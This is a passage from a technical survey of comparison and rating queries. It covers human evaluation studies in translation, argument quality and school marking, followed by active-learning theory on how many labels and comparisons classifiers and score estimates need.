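In *best-worst scaling*, an annotator sees a small set of items, typically four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. With four items, the two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the method with a rating scale for judging how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling produced significantly more reliable scores. However, the same number of annotations can take different amounts of time. In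 the word task of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, a question about four words took about 50% longer than a question about one.

Researchers in machine translation have switched back and forth between the two kinds of query. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, recount the history of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign. In 2006 judges rated fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. A year later the organisers switched to ranking five translations at a time, because judges agreed with each other more when ranking. In 2016 they returned to absolute scores, now from 0 to 100, which are reliable when each item has at least 15. As the systems improved, good human translations began to score below machine output. Since 2021 the campaign has used a more detailed absolute method, in which a professional translator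 marks each error with a category and a severity, and the score is calculated from these errors.

Song and colleagues compared that method with two side-by-side versions. In one, the translator sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both. In the other, the translator only says which is better, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle. The texts were news articles, translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. The same three translators judged each item in all three versions. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes the task harder. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

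| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | 100 | about 120 | about 40 |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation barely raised agreement. The larger gain, in German, came when they still marked errors but could see a second translation. In Hsee's terms, they were giving absolute answers in joint evaluation. In this study, then, seeing two items together mattered more than being asked which was better. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes people's reasons explicit, while a choice alone forces them to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. Agreement was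 highest for the shortest texts in both side-by-side versions, which is consistent with the concern that long items are hard to compare.

Side-by-side marking also made translators more consistent. When two systems made the same mistake in the same text, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. Translators who saw the two side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. This helps explain the ties in the table, because a translator who marks a mistake in one version but misses it in the other gives different scores to translations of equal quality.

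Consistency rose even between translations that nobody had seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues think the comparisons may have sharpened the translators' standards. Experience could also explain the rise, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did both side-by-side versions in 2024, by which time they had another year of practice and had already seen the same texts once.

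Simply choosing the better translation was much the quickest method, taking 60% less time per translation than marking errors. Each choice covers two translations, though, so one comparison takes about 80% as long as marking up one translation. The saving is large because marking errors is laborious, and it would have been smaller against a single overall rating. Choosing was nearly always enough to tell which system was better, since all three methods picked the same winner in nine of ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, the difference in the choice data was small enough to be chance. Developers still need the marked errors to find out what went wrong.

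### Choosing the better argument

Judging the quality of an argument is more like assessing an essay or a chatbot's answer than ordering two prices or ages, which is a matter of fact. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) checked such judgements using reasoning problems with known answers. Teams solved the problems and wrote a justification for each solution, producing 279 texts of about 160 words each. Then 218 Mechanical Turk workers read pairs of justifications for the same problem and chose the better one. If good reasoning tends to lead to correct answers, the workers should more often choose the text from the more accurate team.

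The workers scored 62.2%, where guessing would give 50%, and six experts who had taught logic scored 74.4%. Two workers agreed about 71% of the time and two experts about 81%. The experts judged only nine of the 17 problems, and those were easier on the whole, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. On these nine, the workers' average was about 71% and the experts' about 81%.

The averages combine very different results on individual problems. Workers chose the more accurate team's text 98% of the time for a visual pattern puzzle and 87% for one critical-reasoning question, but only 36% for another, where they usually preferred the justification for the worse answer. On a problem about updating probabilities, which only 7% of the teams got right, workers scored 52% and experts 44%. Seeing two arguments side by side doesn't help readers who can't tell which one is sound, and they can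 consistently prefer one that is persuasive but wrong.

The workers in this study gave no ratings, so the study cannot show whether comparing arguments works better than rating them. Marcoci and colleagues do cite research in which raters agree poorly on argument quality even with detailed guidance.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Education researchers have turned the comparison query into a complete method of marking, called *comparative judgement*. Judges, usually teachers or other experts, look at pairs of students' scripts on a screen and decide which script in each pair is better. Software chooses the pairs and divides them among the judges. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the decisions into a score for every script. Judges need no marking scheme, and researchers value the method for assessing qualities that are hard to define in a rubric, such as how well a student understands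 a concept.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original decisions from 101 judging sessions in 41 papers and recalculated each session's reliability. About three-quarters of the sessions came from education. Half the sessions had 40 items or fewer, and half had 22 judges or fewer. Only a third of the eligible papers found in the literature search had usable data, so the sample may favour well-organised studies.

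There are two common measures of reliability. *Scale separation reliability* estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.6, the reliability is 0.85. Reliability depends on the scripts as well as the judges. It will be low for a class of very similar essays, even with careful judges, because the essays differ little in quality.

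*Split-halves reliability* is easier to interpret. The analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits scores to each group's decisions separately, and correlates the two sets of scores. The analyst repeats this many times and takes the median correlation. Because each group provides only half the data, this underestimates the reliability of the full group. A standard correction replaces the correlation ρ with 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

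The median across the 101 sessions was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. The correction would raise 0.79 to about 0.88, so the two measures roughly agree. Individual sessions ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 on scale separation and from 0.26 to 0.99 on split halves. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that scale separation can stand in for agreement between groups of judges if researchers aim for at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

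They also conclude that ten comparisons for every script are generally enough. For 100 scripts, that means about 1,000 comparisons, with each script appearing in about 20 of them because each comparison involves two scripts. Verhavert and colleagues had earlier analyzed 49 education studies and found that a script must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a scale separation reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90.

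More comparisons do not always produce highly reliable scores. In three sessions where members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas, reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. People like different foods, so even the favourites often lose and the scores end up close together. High reliability means that another group of similar judges would produce similar scores. Those scores could still be wrong if the judges shared a mistake, as Marcoci and colleagues' workers apparently did on some problems.

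### Pairing scripts by their current scores

Predictable comparisons provide little information, so some marking systems use *adaptive* pairing. They update the scores as decisions come in and use them to choose the next pairs, usually scripts with similar scores. Supporters say this produces a reliable scale with fewer comparisons.

Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello object that adaptive pairing inflates scale separation reliability. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the scripts are equally good and the judges choose at random. After a few rounds, some scripts have won every time by luck and others have lost every time. Adaptive pairing now matches the lucky scripts with each other and the unlucky ones with each other. The two groups are rarely compared again, so the apparent gap between them persists, whereas random pairing would keep comparing them and the gap would shrink. The fitted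 scores are therefore widely spread, and the reliability formula counts most of that spread as real differences in quality.

The sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed fit this objection. Scale separation reliability averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive sessions with a similar number of comparisons per script. This difference alone can't settle the matter, because adaptive pairing would also raise reliability if it worked as its supporters say. But the figure can be high even when judges choose at random, so a high value isn't evidence that they chose well. Kinnear and colleagues left the adaptive sessions out of their main analysis, and report that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing. A sounder check is to have a second group of judges compare the same scripts independently and see whether the two groups' scores match.

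The same problem could arise wherever an algorithm chooses the pairs and the analyst then judges data quality by how far apart the scores lie. The problem is that the usual reliability formula no longer measures what it should, which does not make it a bad idea to choose pairs with an algorithm.

### Marking time against a rubric

With ten comparisons per script, comparative judgement takes less total time than marking each script once only if a comparison takes less than a tenth as long as marking a script with the rubric. If two teachers mark every script, a comparison must take less than a fifth as long. Judges who read both scripts in full for every comparison are far too slow to meet either threshold, because together they read each script about 20 times.

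Judges can save time by skimming or by remembering scripts from earlier pairs. Marcoci and colleagues' workers saw the same texts repeatedly, and their median decision took 9 seconds. The mean, which determines the total time, was 30 seconds because the first reading of a text takes much longer. A few workers who left the page open may also have raised it. At that mean, ten comparisons per text would take five minutes for a text of about 160 words, and the study collected about 20 decisions per text, or roughly ten minutes of work. Scoring so short a text against a rubric would probably take less time.

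Comparative judgement is therefore likely to take more time per script than single marking, but its results combine the opinions of many judges. A fair comparison would give the rubric the same total time, for example by having several teachers mark each script and averaging their marks. Averaging reduces random error in ratings too, but it does not remove the effect of a lenient or severe marker unless the same people mark every script or the analyst adjusts for them. Song and colleagues cite studies in which comparative judgement made teachers' assessment of writing more consistent and accurate, so the extra time may be worthwhile where a rubric works badly. It would be hard to justify for a spelling test, where a teacher can count the mistakes.

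Using fewer comparisons reduces the markers' work. If A beats B and B beats C, the marker can assume that A would beat C without comparing them. Marcoci and colleagues used this to sort arguments with an AVL tree, a structure that places each new item by comparing it with one near the middle of the current order, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Placing the hundredth item takes around seven comparisons instead of 99. They found that this greatly reduced the number of judgements with little loss of accuracy. However, a wrong decision at the first step puts an item in the wrong half of the ranking, and later comparisons cannot correct the mistake.

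## Proofs about how many questions a classifier needs

Once comparisons have put the items in order, a learner can use *binary search* to find where to split the list into two classes. It gets a label for the middle item, which determines the labels of one half of the list, and then repeats the step on the other half. Kane and colleagues calculate that this takes at most log n + 2 labels for n items, where log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1. For 1,000 items, that is about 12 labels.

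Sorting takes far more queries. Any method needs at least about 8,500 comparisons on average to put 1,000 items in order, and the usual estimate, n log n, is about 10,000. The scheme saves 988 of the 1,000 labels, so it is worthwhile only if a comparison takes less than about a tenth of the effort of a label. For a million items, the limit is about a twentieth. In the crowdsourcing studies that timed both, a comparison took about as long as a rating, so sorting would have taken the workers longer than labelling every item. But if a label takes as much effort as 50 comparisons, as it might when it requires surgery, sorting and searching 1,000 patients takes about a fifth of the effort of labelling them all.

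Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, object that a full sort collects information the learner doesn't need, since the order of two positive items affects neither label. The learner can avoid most of the sorting by labelling as it goes. It picks an item at random, then asks people to label it and compare it with all the others. If the item is positive, so is everything that beats it, and the learner continues with the rest. With 1,000 items, half of them positive, this takes about 14 labels and 3,300 comparisons on average, so it takes less effort than labelling every item if a comparison takes less than about three-tenths of the effort of a label. The method still needs at least one question per item, because people's answers are its only information about the items. A learner would need descriptions of the items to ask fewer questions.

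### Why labels alone can be slow

Suppose each film is described by two numbers, such as its length and its share of action scenes, so that it is a point on a plane. Suppose also that a straight line separates the films a person likes from the rest. Theorists call each side of the line a *half-plane*, or a *half-space* when items have more than two numbers. The hidden function f is then a weighted sum of an item's numbers plus a constant, and its size is proportional to the item's distance from the line. One answer can therefore reveal something about other items.

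If the learner can ask only for labels, this may not help at all. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, explain why using points on a curve, such as a circle. A line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others. If every answer so far has been "negative", any point the learner has not asked about could still be the only positive one, so the learner has to ask about nearly every point. Comparisons shorten the search because f rises to a single peak and falls again around the circle, so comparing a few points shows which way the peak lies. Among 1,000 points, the learner can find the one with the highest f in a few dozen comparisons, then ask for one label to see whether it is positive.

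Learning from labels can also take many queries on more ordinary data. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) study normally distributed points with d numbers each. If a share p of the points is positive, finding the first positive takes about 1/p labels. When d is large, it barely helps the learner find the next one, because nearly any two points in the pool lie in unrelated directions from the centre. The learner needs about d positives before their average is in the right direction, which takes about d/p labels. With 100 numbers per item and 1% positives, that is on the order of 10,000 labels. Choosing which items to label saves almost no labels compared with picking items at random, unless the pool is exponentially large in d.

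Wang and Dughmi note that a learner that could invent items would avoid the problem on the plane, because it could ask about whichever items were most informative. But invented items may mean nothing to the person judging them. Kane and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Kevin Lang and Eric Baum in which such questions worked poorly when a person had to answer them. Comparisons offer some of the same benefit with real items. Asking which of two films scores higher amounts to asking for a label on an invented item, the difference between them, because the constant in f cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

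### Inferring labels on a plane

Kane and colleagues' algorithm for half-planes works in rounds:

1. Draw 30 points at random from those without a label, and ask for the label of each.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the positive point closest to the line, q, and the negative point closest to it, v.
3. Imagine a rubber band around the positive points in the sample. The point q is one of its corners. Call the neighbouring corners p and r, and draw rays from q through each of them to form a wedge.
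4. Label every point in this wedge positive. Build a wedge at v in the same way, label its points negative, and start again with the points that remain.

The inferred labels are always correct if the answers are. Since q is the closest positive point to the line, moving from q towards p or r never brings you closer to the line. You can reach every point in the wedge from q by combining these two movements. Suppose f is 1 at q, 3 at p and 2 at r. Going twice the distance from q to p adds 4, and going one and a half times the distance from q to r adds 1.5, so f is 6.5 at the end point. The learner doesn't have these numbers, but the answers establish that f is above zero at q and that neither movement can lower it, so f is above zero throughout the wedge.

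The wedges also tend to cover most of the pool. All 30 sampled points fall inside them, and six of those points are enough to determine both wedges. If the wedges covered less than half of the pool, the other 24 points would all have landed inside them by chance. For any particular six points, the probability of this is less than 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. There are about 594,000 ways to choose six points from 30, so the probability that it happens for at least one choice is below 4%.

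Kane and colleagues assume only that a round settles at least half of the remaining points at least half of the time. A million points need about 20 halvings. At two rounds per halving and 60 queries per round, the total is 2,400 queries, at least half of them labels. With the 4% failure rate, the total is closer to 1,250. Sorting a million points would take more than 18 million comparisons. The algorithm is less useful on small pools. For 1,000 points, the guarantee is 1,200 queries, which is more than the 1,000 needed to label every point.

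### Inference dimension

The method extends to other kinds of classifier if the answers about some items often determine the labels of others. Kane and colleagues measure this with the *inference dimension*. It is the smallest number k such that, whatever the true classifier is, any k items include at least one whose label follows from the label and comparison answers about the other k − 1.

For a cut-off on a line, the inference dimension is 3, even without comparisons. If three points share a label, the outer two determine the middle one. If their labels differ, the middle point shares its label with one of its neighbours, and that neighbour's label follows from the other two. For half-planes the inference dimension is 5, and a simple argument shows that it is at most 7. Among seven points, at least four share a label. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, it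 must share their label. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and the corner opposite the one closest to the line lies in the closest corner's wedge, so its label follows too. With labels alone, half-planes have no finite inference dimension, as the points on the circle show.

To see why a small k means few queries, take 4k + 1 random items. Since any k of them include one whose label follows from the rest, we can remove such an item, find another among those left, and continue until fewer than k remain. At least 3k + 1 of the items are therefore inferable from the others. Now treat 4k of the items as the learner's sample and the last as a new item. Any of them could equally well have been last, so the new item is inferable with probability at least (3k + 1)/(4k + 1), which is more than three-quarters. A sample of 4k items therefore settles three-quarters of the pool on average, and at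 least half of it at least half of the time. If q(4k) is the number of queries needed to sort and label 4k items, the expected total for n items is at most

2 q(4k) log n

Conversely, if the inference dimension is greater than k, there are k items and a classifier for which any one label could be different without changing any answer about the others. The learner therefore has to ask about every item, and since a query involves at most two items, it needs at least k/2 queries. Let ε be the share of items that the finished classifier may get wrong. In the worst case, the number of queries therefore grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite, and with 1/ε if it is infinite. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% adds a fixed number of queries in the first case and multiplies the number by ten in the second.

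### Where comparisons stop helping

With three numbers per item, the inference dimension of half-spaces is infinite. Kane and colleagues prove this with a set of classifiers for which comparisons are almost useless. Number the items from 1 to n, and let classifier i give item x the score

Mˣ (1 − 2(x − i)²)

The score is positive only when x = i, so each classifier picks out a single item. If M is large enough (8 will do), the factor Mˣ dominates, and the absolute values of the scores increase with x for every classifier. The order of the negative items is therefore fixed in advance. A query gives the learner information only if it involves item i, and nothing indicates beforehand which item that is. The scores are weighted sums of Mˣ, xMˣ and x²Mˣ, so three numbers per item are enough for the construction.

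With 1,000 items and M = 8, the furthest item is roughly 10⁹⁰⁰ times as far from the boundary as the nearest. Real data are not like this, and Kane and colleagues show that either of two restrictions makes the inference dimension finite again. One is limited precision, meaning that the numbers describing an item are whole numbers up to some maximum. The other is a limit on the ratio of the furthest item's distance from the boundary to the nearest item's. The bound depends on this ratio only through its logarithm, so even a ratio of a million to one is acceptable.

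These guarantees save many queries only when the pool is very large. Suppose each item is a list of yes-or-no features. Twenty features allow about a million different items, and the formulas in the proof give a bound of roughly 660,000 queries, which is not much better than labeling every item. Forty features allow about a trillion items, but the bound rises only to about 3 million. The bounds also grow with the number of features. When there are as many features as items, comparisons can again be useless, even if every item is far from the boundary.

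*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) instead restricts how the items are distributed. It assumes that few items lie extremely far from the center and that few fall in any thin slice of the space. Normally distributed data meet both conditions, as do data spread evenly over any convex shape. Difficult sets of items can still occur, but a random sample is extremely unlikely to contain a large one.

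One of their algorithms first uses comparisons to estimate the direction of the boundary. Comparisons can't reveal the boundary's position, so the algorithm then orders the items along the estimated direction and uses labels to find the cut-off by binary search. For a broad family of distributions, it needs about d log(1/ε) queries in total, which is close to the minimum for any method that uses yes-or-no questions.

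The saving depends on both comparisons and the ability to choose the items. The table shows how the number of queries or sampled items grows when the items are spread evenly over a ball, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

| | Items drawn at random | Items chosen by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | d/ε | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) |
| Labels and comparisons | at least 1/ε | d log(1/ε) |

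With nine numbers per item, the exponent in the top right cell is 0.8, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about six times as many labels. Comparisons do not help when items are drawn at random, because the positives may occupy only a sliver at the edge of the ball. Until the sample includes an item from that sliver, every label and comparison is the same as if there were no positives.

Comparisons help even more when the learner may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong, as with the half-plane algorithm. With labels alone, such a learner needs at least about (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) queries. For nine numbers per item (d = 9) and a 1% share of "don't know" answers (ε = 0.01), that is roughly 100 million. With comparisons it needs about d log²(1/ε), or roughly 400. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) instead studies queries about a whole region of items at once.

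### Sorting with wrong answers

The proofs so far assume that every answer is correct. In the half-plane algorithm, a single wrong comparison could put q in the wrong place and permanently mislabel part of the pool. Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called ADGAC (Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons) that tolerates some wrong answers, including cycles and answers that change when the same two items appear in the opposite order.

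ADGAC first sorts the items with Quicksort, which picks one item, compares the rest with it, splits them into two parts and repeats this within each part. Quicksort always produces a list, even if the answers contradict each other. ADGAC then cuts the list into equal groups and runs a binary search over the groups instead of single items. It decides each group's label by a majority vote among a few labelled members. Suppose it divides 1,000 items into 40 groups of 25 and uses 11 labels for each group it checks. Quicksort takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, and the search takes at most six steps, or 66 labels. The search would still take at most 66 labels if the 40 groups held a million items.

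The full method keeps a set of candidate classifiers, runs ADGAC only on items that the candidates disagree about so that it doesn't have to sort the whole pool, and uses the resulting labels to eliminate candidates. The number of labels it needs doesn't depend on d, a measure of the classifiers' complexity that is roughly the number of features for half-spaces. Learning a classifier with a thousand features therefore takes about as many labels as finding a cut-off on a line. No method can use fewer, because comparisons alone can't determine where the cut-off is.

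The total number of queries still grows with d. Xu and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about d log(1/ε) labels and comparisons combined, so most of the queries become comparisons rather than going away. The total can also fall if labels become unreliable near the boundary. Comparisons then make the total grow with the sum of a complexity factor and a noise factor, instead of their product. If each factor is 100, that means about 200 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

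However, the comparisons have to be very accurate. To get a classifier with error ε, ADGAC needs a comparison error rate of about ε² or less. Suppose a block of positive items, a tenth of the pool, is ranked just below a block of negative items of the same size. Only 2% of all pairs are in the wrong order, but at least 10% of the items get the wrong label wherever the learner puts the cut-off. Xu and colleagues prove that if the learner uses labels only to place the cut-off, the worst-case classification error is the square root of the comparison error.

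Even in the easiest of Shah and colleagues' tasks, workers got 6% of direct comparisons wrong, and the square root of 6% is about 24%. The 6% is not strictly comparable to the error rate in Xu and colleagues' bound, which counts only mistakes on pairs from different classes. The bound also assumes the most damaging pattern of mistakes. Scattered mistakes do less harm because they partly cancel out in a long list. Shared misconceptions, like those that led workers in Marcoci and colleagues' study to prefer the justification for a wrong answer, are closer to the worst case.

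### Inference with wrong answers

ADGAC uses comparisons to correct the labels but leaves mistakes in the comparisons, so it cannot fix the half-plane algorithm, which needs both to be right. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, solve this with a sorting method by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel that looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability, it puts each of n items within roughly log n places of its true position. The learner therefore draws inferences only from items that are far apart in the list, because their order is reliable. Repeating a question wouldn't help, because the paper assumes that an expert who makes a mistake will repeat it.

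If every answer is right with a probability of at least ½ + λ, the number of queries still grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, or a power of that logarithm. But the bound also includes a factor of 1/λ¹⁰. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% halves λ from 0.4 to 0.2 and multiplies the bound by 1,024. Workers who compared AirBnB prices were wrong about 30% of the time. A better algorithm might need far fewer queries, since nobody has shown that the tenth power is necessary.

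The logarithmic saving disappears if answers become close to random as items get closer to each other and to the boundary. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the number of queries must then grow with a power of 1/ε, and conclude that the main benefit of comparisons in this case is reliability. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, because when two items have nearly equal latent scores, the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by only about a quarter of the difference in scores. If labels near the boundary become uncertain at the same rate, the bound is proportional to 1/ε. Kane and colleagues had suggested the Bradley-Terry model as a natural way to add noise to their algorithm, but the exponential saving does not hold in general under that model.

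### Asking which item is harder to classify

Cui and Sato replace labels with a second kind of comparison. The learner asks which of two items is more likely to be positive, and also which is harder to classify. The hardest items should lie near the boundary, so the learner can use them as a substitute for it. It finds a small set of these items with a knockout tournament, then compares every other item with each member of the set and labels it positive if it looks more positive than most of them.

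This gets around the missing zero point because the new question is partly absolute. To say which item is harder to classify, a person needs some sense of where the boundary is, so the answer includes some of the information a label would have given.

Cui and Sato's theory calls for up to 35 stand-ins if as many as 40% of the comparisons are wrong. With 1,000 items, that means nearly 34,000 comparisons in the second stage alone, so the method saves money only if a comparison costs less than about a thirty-fifth as much as a label. In simulations on eight sets of images, with 40% of the answers wrong and no question repeated, 35 stand-ins gave correct labels for 76% to 82% of the images, compared with 66% to 69% for ten stand-ins. Classifiers trained on the labels from 35 stand-ins were more accurate than the labels themselves, at 81% to 94% on new images, because errors in neighbouring items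 partly cancelled out.

Crowdworkers found the new comparison question only slightly easier than labelling. Fifty annotators looked at pairs of handwritten Japanese characters, each either "na" or "wo" in an old cursive script. They rated the two questions on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally hard and lower numbers meant the comparison was easier. The average was 2.75. It was 2.57 when both characters were easy to read and 2.84, not significantly different from 3, when both were difficult. Cui and Sato argue that guessing between two equally difficult images does no harm. In a test with 25 images and real answers, their method performed about as well as ordinary labelling. The method might be useful where people can't or won't commit to a label, but the small difference in difficulty does not justify 35 comparisons per item.

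### Comparing two answers to one input

All of these algorithms compare two inputs on one scale. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) analyses the other task, choosing the better of two outputs for one input. It cites as motivation language models trained on human comparisons to write summaries and follow instructions. In its model, each class in a fixed list of k has a hidden score for each input, and the learner has to predict the class with the highest score. The learner does not need a zero point to do this, but it also cannot tell whether the best class is any good.

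Finding the best of k classes for one input takes k − 1 comparisons, with the winner of each compared against the next class. Yona and colleagues prove that, for randomly drawn inputs, also knowing the order of the losing classes does not help a learner in the worst case. They put the inputs on a line and give each class a centre, and the best class for an input is the one with the nearest centre. In their construction, two centres can shift in a way that changes the winner at one input but leaves the full ranking at every other input the same, so a learner that has seen only those other inputs cannot detect the change. Whether it is given the best class or the full ranking for each input, the learner needs a number of inputs proportional to k/ε.

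Comparisons do help when the learner can choose its questions, provided it doesn't use them to find the winner for each input in turn. When the inputs lie on a line, each class shares a boundary with at most two others. The learner first works out the order of the classes by comparing them at the leftmost and rightmost inputs, then uses binary search to find the boundary between each pair of neighbours. The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes, k, whereas it grows with k² if the learner finds the winners one input at a time. With 100 classes and 10,000 inputs, the formulas give about 2,700 comparisons for the first method and nearly 20,000 for the second.

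In higher dimensions, the saving depends on how many pairs of classes share a boundary and whether the learner can identify those pairs. Yona and colleagues tested a practical version on 70,000 drawings from 345 categories, with a trained linear model in place of the human judge. Comparing only neighbouring categories took fewer questions than running tournaments. The advantage was larger when they reduced each drawing to five numbers than to 15, because more categories were neighbours with 15.

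This is the closest of these models to the preference data behind chatbots, but it matches that data only loosely. A chatbot has no fixed list of answers that recurs from one prompt to the next, so nothing obviously corresponds to two neighbouring classes. The judges in the model also never make mistakes and can always choose. Yona and colleagues leave open what to do when two outputs are too close to rank or equally bad, and how to combine comparisons with direct answers that cost a different amount.

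## Proofs about estimating scores from comparisons and ratings

A classifier only has to put each item on the correct side of a boundary. When the goal is to score every item, each answer changes the estimates slightly, and the important measure is how quickly they converge as answers accumulate.

Statisticians judge such problems by the *minimax error*. For any method of turning answers into scores, the worst-case error is its average error at the true scores where that average is largest. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Shah and colleagues studied it for both kinds of query, measuring error as the squared difference between the estimated and true scores.

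### The same rate for both kinds of answer

Suppose the learner has d items and can afford n answers. With ratings, each item gets n/d of them, and Shah and colleagues assume that a rating equals the true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σc. The minimax squared error per item is then

σc² d/n

With comparisons, they spread the n answers evenly over all the pairs and use Thurstone's model with noise σ. They proved that the minimax error per item lies between

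b₁σ² d/n and b₂σ² d/n

The multipliers b₁ and b₂ depend only on how wide the range of scores is relative to the noise. If people give 10,000 ratings in total to 100 items, with a noise of 20 points, the squared error is 4, so a typical estimate is off by 2 points. Doubling the number of answers halves the squared error for both ratings and comparisons, and doubling the number of items doubles it.

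As the data grow, an item's share of wins converges at the same rate as an average of ratings. Ratings therefore don't gain an increasing advantage over comparisons, even though a rating can carry six or seven bits and a comparison at most one. The choice between the two depends on the noise in each answer and the range of the scores, not on the number of items or answers.

The result requires at least two comparisons of every pair, or about a million comparisons for 1,000 items. It also assumes the noise level is known and fixes the average score at zero, so it does not address the missing zero point and unit.

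### How accurate a comparison has to be

The formulas imply that comparisons give the lower error if b₂σ² < σc², and that ratings do if b₁σ² > σc². When σc² lies between b₁σ² and b₂σ², the proof doesn't establish which is better. The constants in the 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues make this gap so wide that real tasks fall well inside it. If the scores of any two items differ by at most 2σ, comparisons are certain to be better only when ratings are more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and ratings are certain to be better only when they are less than about 1/240 as noisy.

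A standard large-sample approximation is more useful in practice. When all the scores are close together relative to the noise, the squared error from comparisons is about 0.79σ² d/n, so comparisons give a smaller error than ratings if σ is less than about 1.13σc. This is a stricter test than the one in the crowdsourcing experiments, which checked whether a direct comparison was more accurate than the difference between two ratings, which has a noise of √2σc, or about 1.41σc. Shah et al. concluded from the experiments in the 2015 version of the paper that σ < σc, but in the 2016 journal version they conclude only that σ < √2σc. If σ is between 1.13σc and 1.41σc, the same number of ratings would give better scores even though people order a pair more accurately by comparing directly.

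In the image-search example, where ratings had a noise of 20, a direct comparison with a noise of 25 would order two images more reliably than their ratings would. But ordering by ratings uses two answers, which also help place both images relative to all the others. Comparisons would need a noise below about 23 to give better scores than the same number of ratings.

The crowd data fall on both sides of this line. If all the pairs in a task were equally far apart, the error rates would imply that σ is about 0.87σc for circles and 1.20σc for ages. These figures are rough, and the approximation assumes normal noise. A few wild guesses can ruin an average of ratings but would add only a few wrong answers to a set of comparisons.

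Comparisons are less informative when scores are spread widely, because the results become predictable. When two items are 2σ apart, about five comparisons provide as much information about the gap as one comparison does when the gap is near zero. At 3σ, it takes about 44. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error is infinite if the scores are unbounded, since no finite number of answers can distinguish an item that wins 99.99% of the time from one that wins even more often. Ratings do not have this problem if the scale is long enough.

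If comparisons are also faster than ratings, the learner can collect more of them in the same time. When a rating takes t times as long as a comparison, σ²/t replaces σ² in both conditions, and the limit for closely spaced items rises from 1.13σc to 1.13√t σc. If a comparison took less than about 64% as long as a rating, comparisons would be the better choice even if comparing two items directly were no more accurate than subtracting their ratings. In the crowdsourcing studies, however, a comparison took about as long as a rating.

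Since the theory can't be used to choose between comparisons and ratings in advance, Shah and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question about a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This takes little effort, but it requires some known answers, which are rare in matters of taste.

### Ratings on a coarse scale

Ratings do worse when the scale is coarse and people use it differently. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) considers users who all agree on the order of the items but have personal thresholds, and each user gives a thumbs-up to every item above their threshold. A user's answers can separate two items only if that user's threshold lies between the items' scores. If everyone had the same threshold, their ratings could only split the items into two groups, however many users there were.

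The learner doesn't know users' thresholds in advance, so to separate two items it has to keep asking new users until one has a threshold between the items' scores. If scores and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, separating two items that are 0.001 apart takes 1,000 users on average. Random scores can be arbitrarily close together, so the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a handful of items. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a ranking with only a few items out of place needs a number of users proportional to the square of the number of items. For 1,000 items that is on the order of a million users, while sorting by error-free comparisons takes about 10,000 questions.

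The contrast is less stark than it looks. The model assumes that anyone can order any two items, however close, and most of the million users are needed to separate nearly identical items. Real people comparing such items would be close to guessing. If the scores were evenly spaced, about 7,000 users would be enough for a perfect ranking. If each item may be a few places from its true position, the number of users needed grows only in proportion to the number of items.

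### Which pairs to compare

So far, every pair has been compared equally often. A learner with a limited budget may compare only some pairs, and which pairs it chooses can matter more than whether it uses comparisons or ratings.

Suppose annotators see 100 items in sequence and compare each with the one before, so that the comparisons form a chain. To estimate the score gap between the first and last items, the analyst has to add up 99 estimated gaps, and the errors accumulate. If the annotators instead compare every item with the same reference item, the comparisons form a star, and any two items are at most two comparisons apart.

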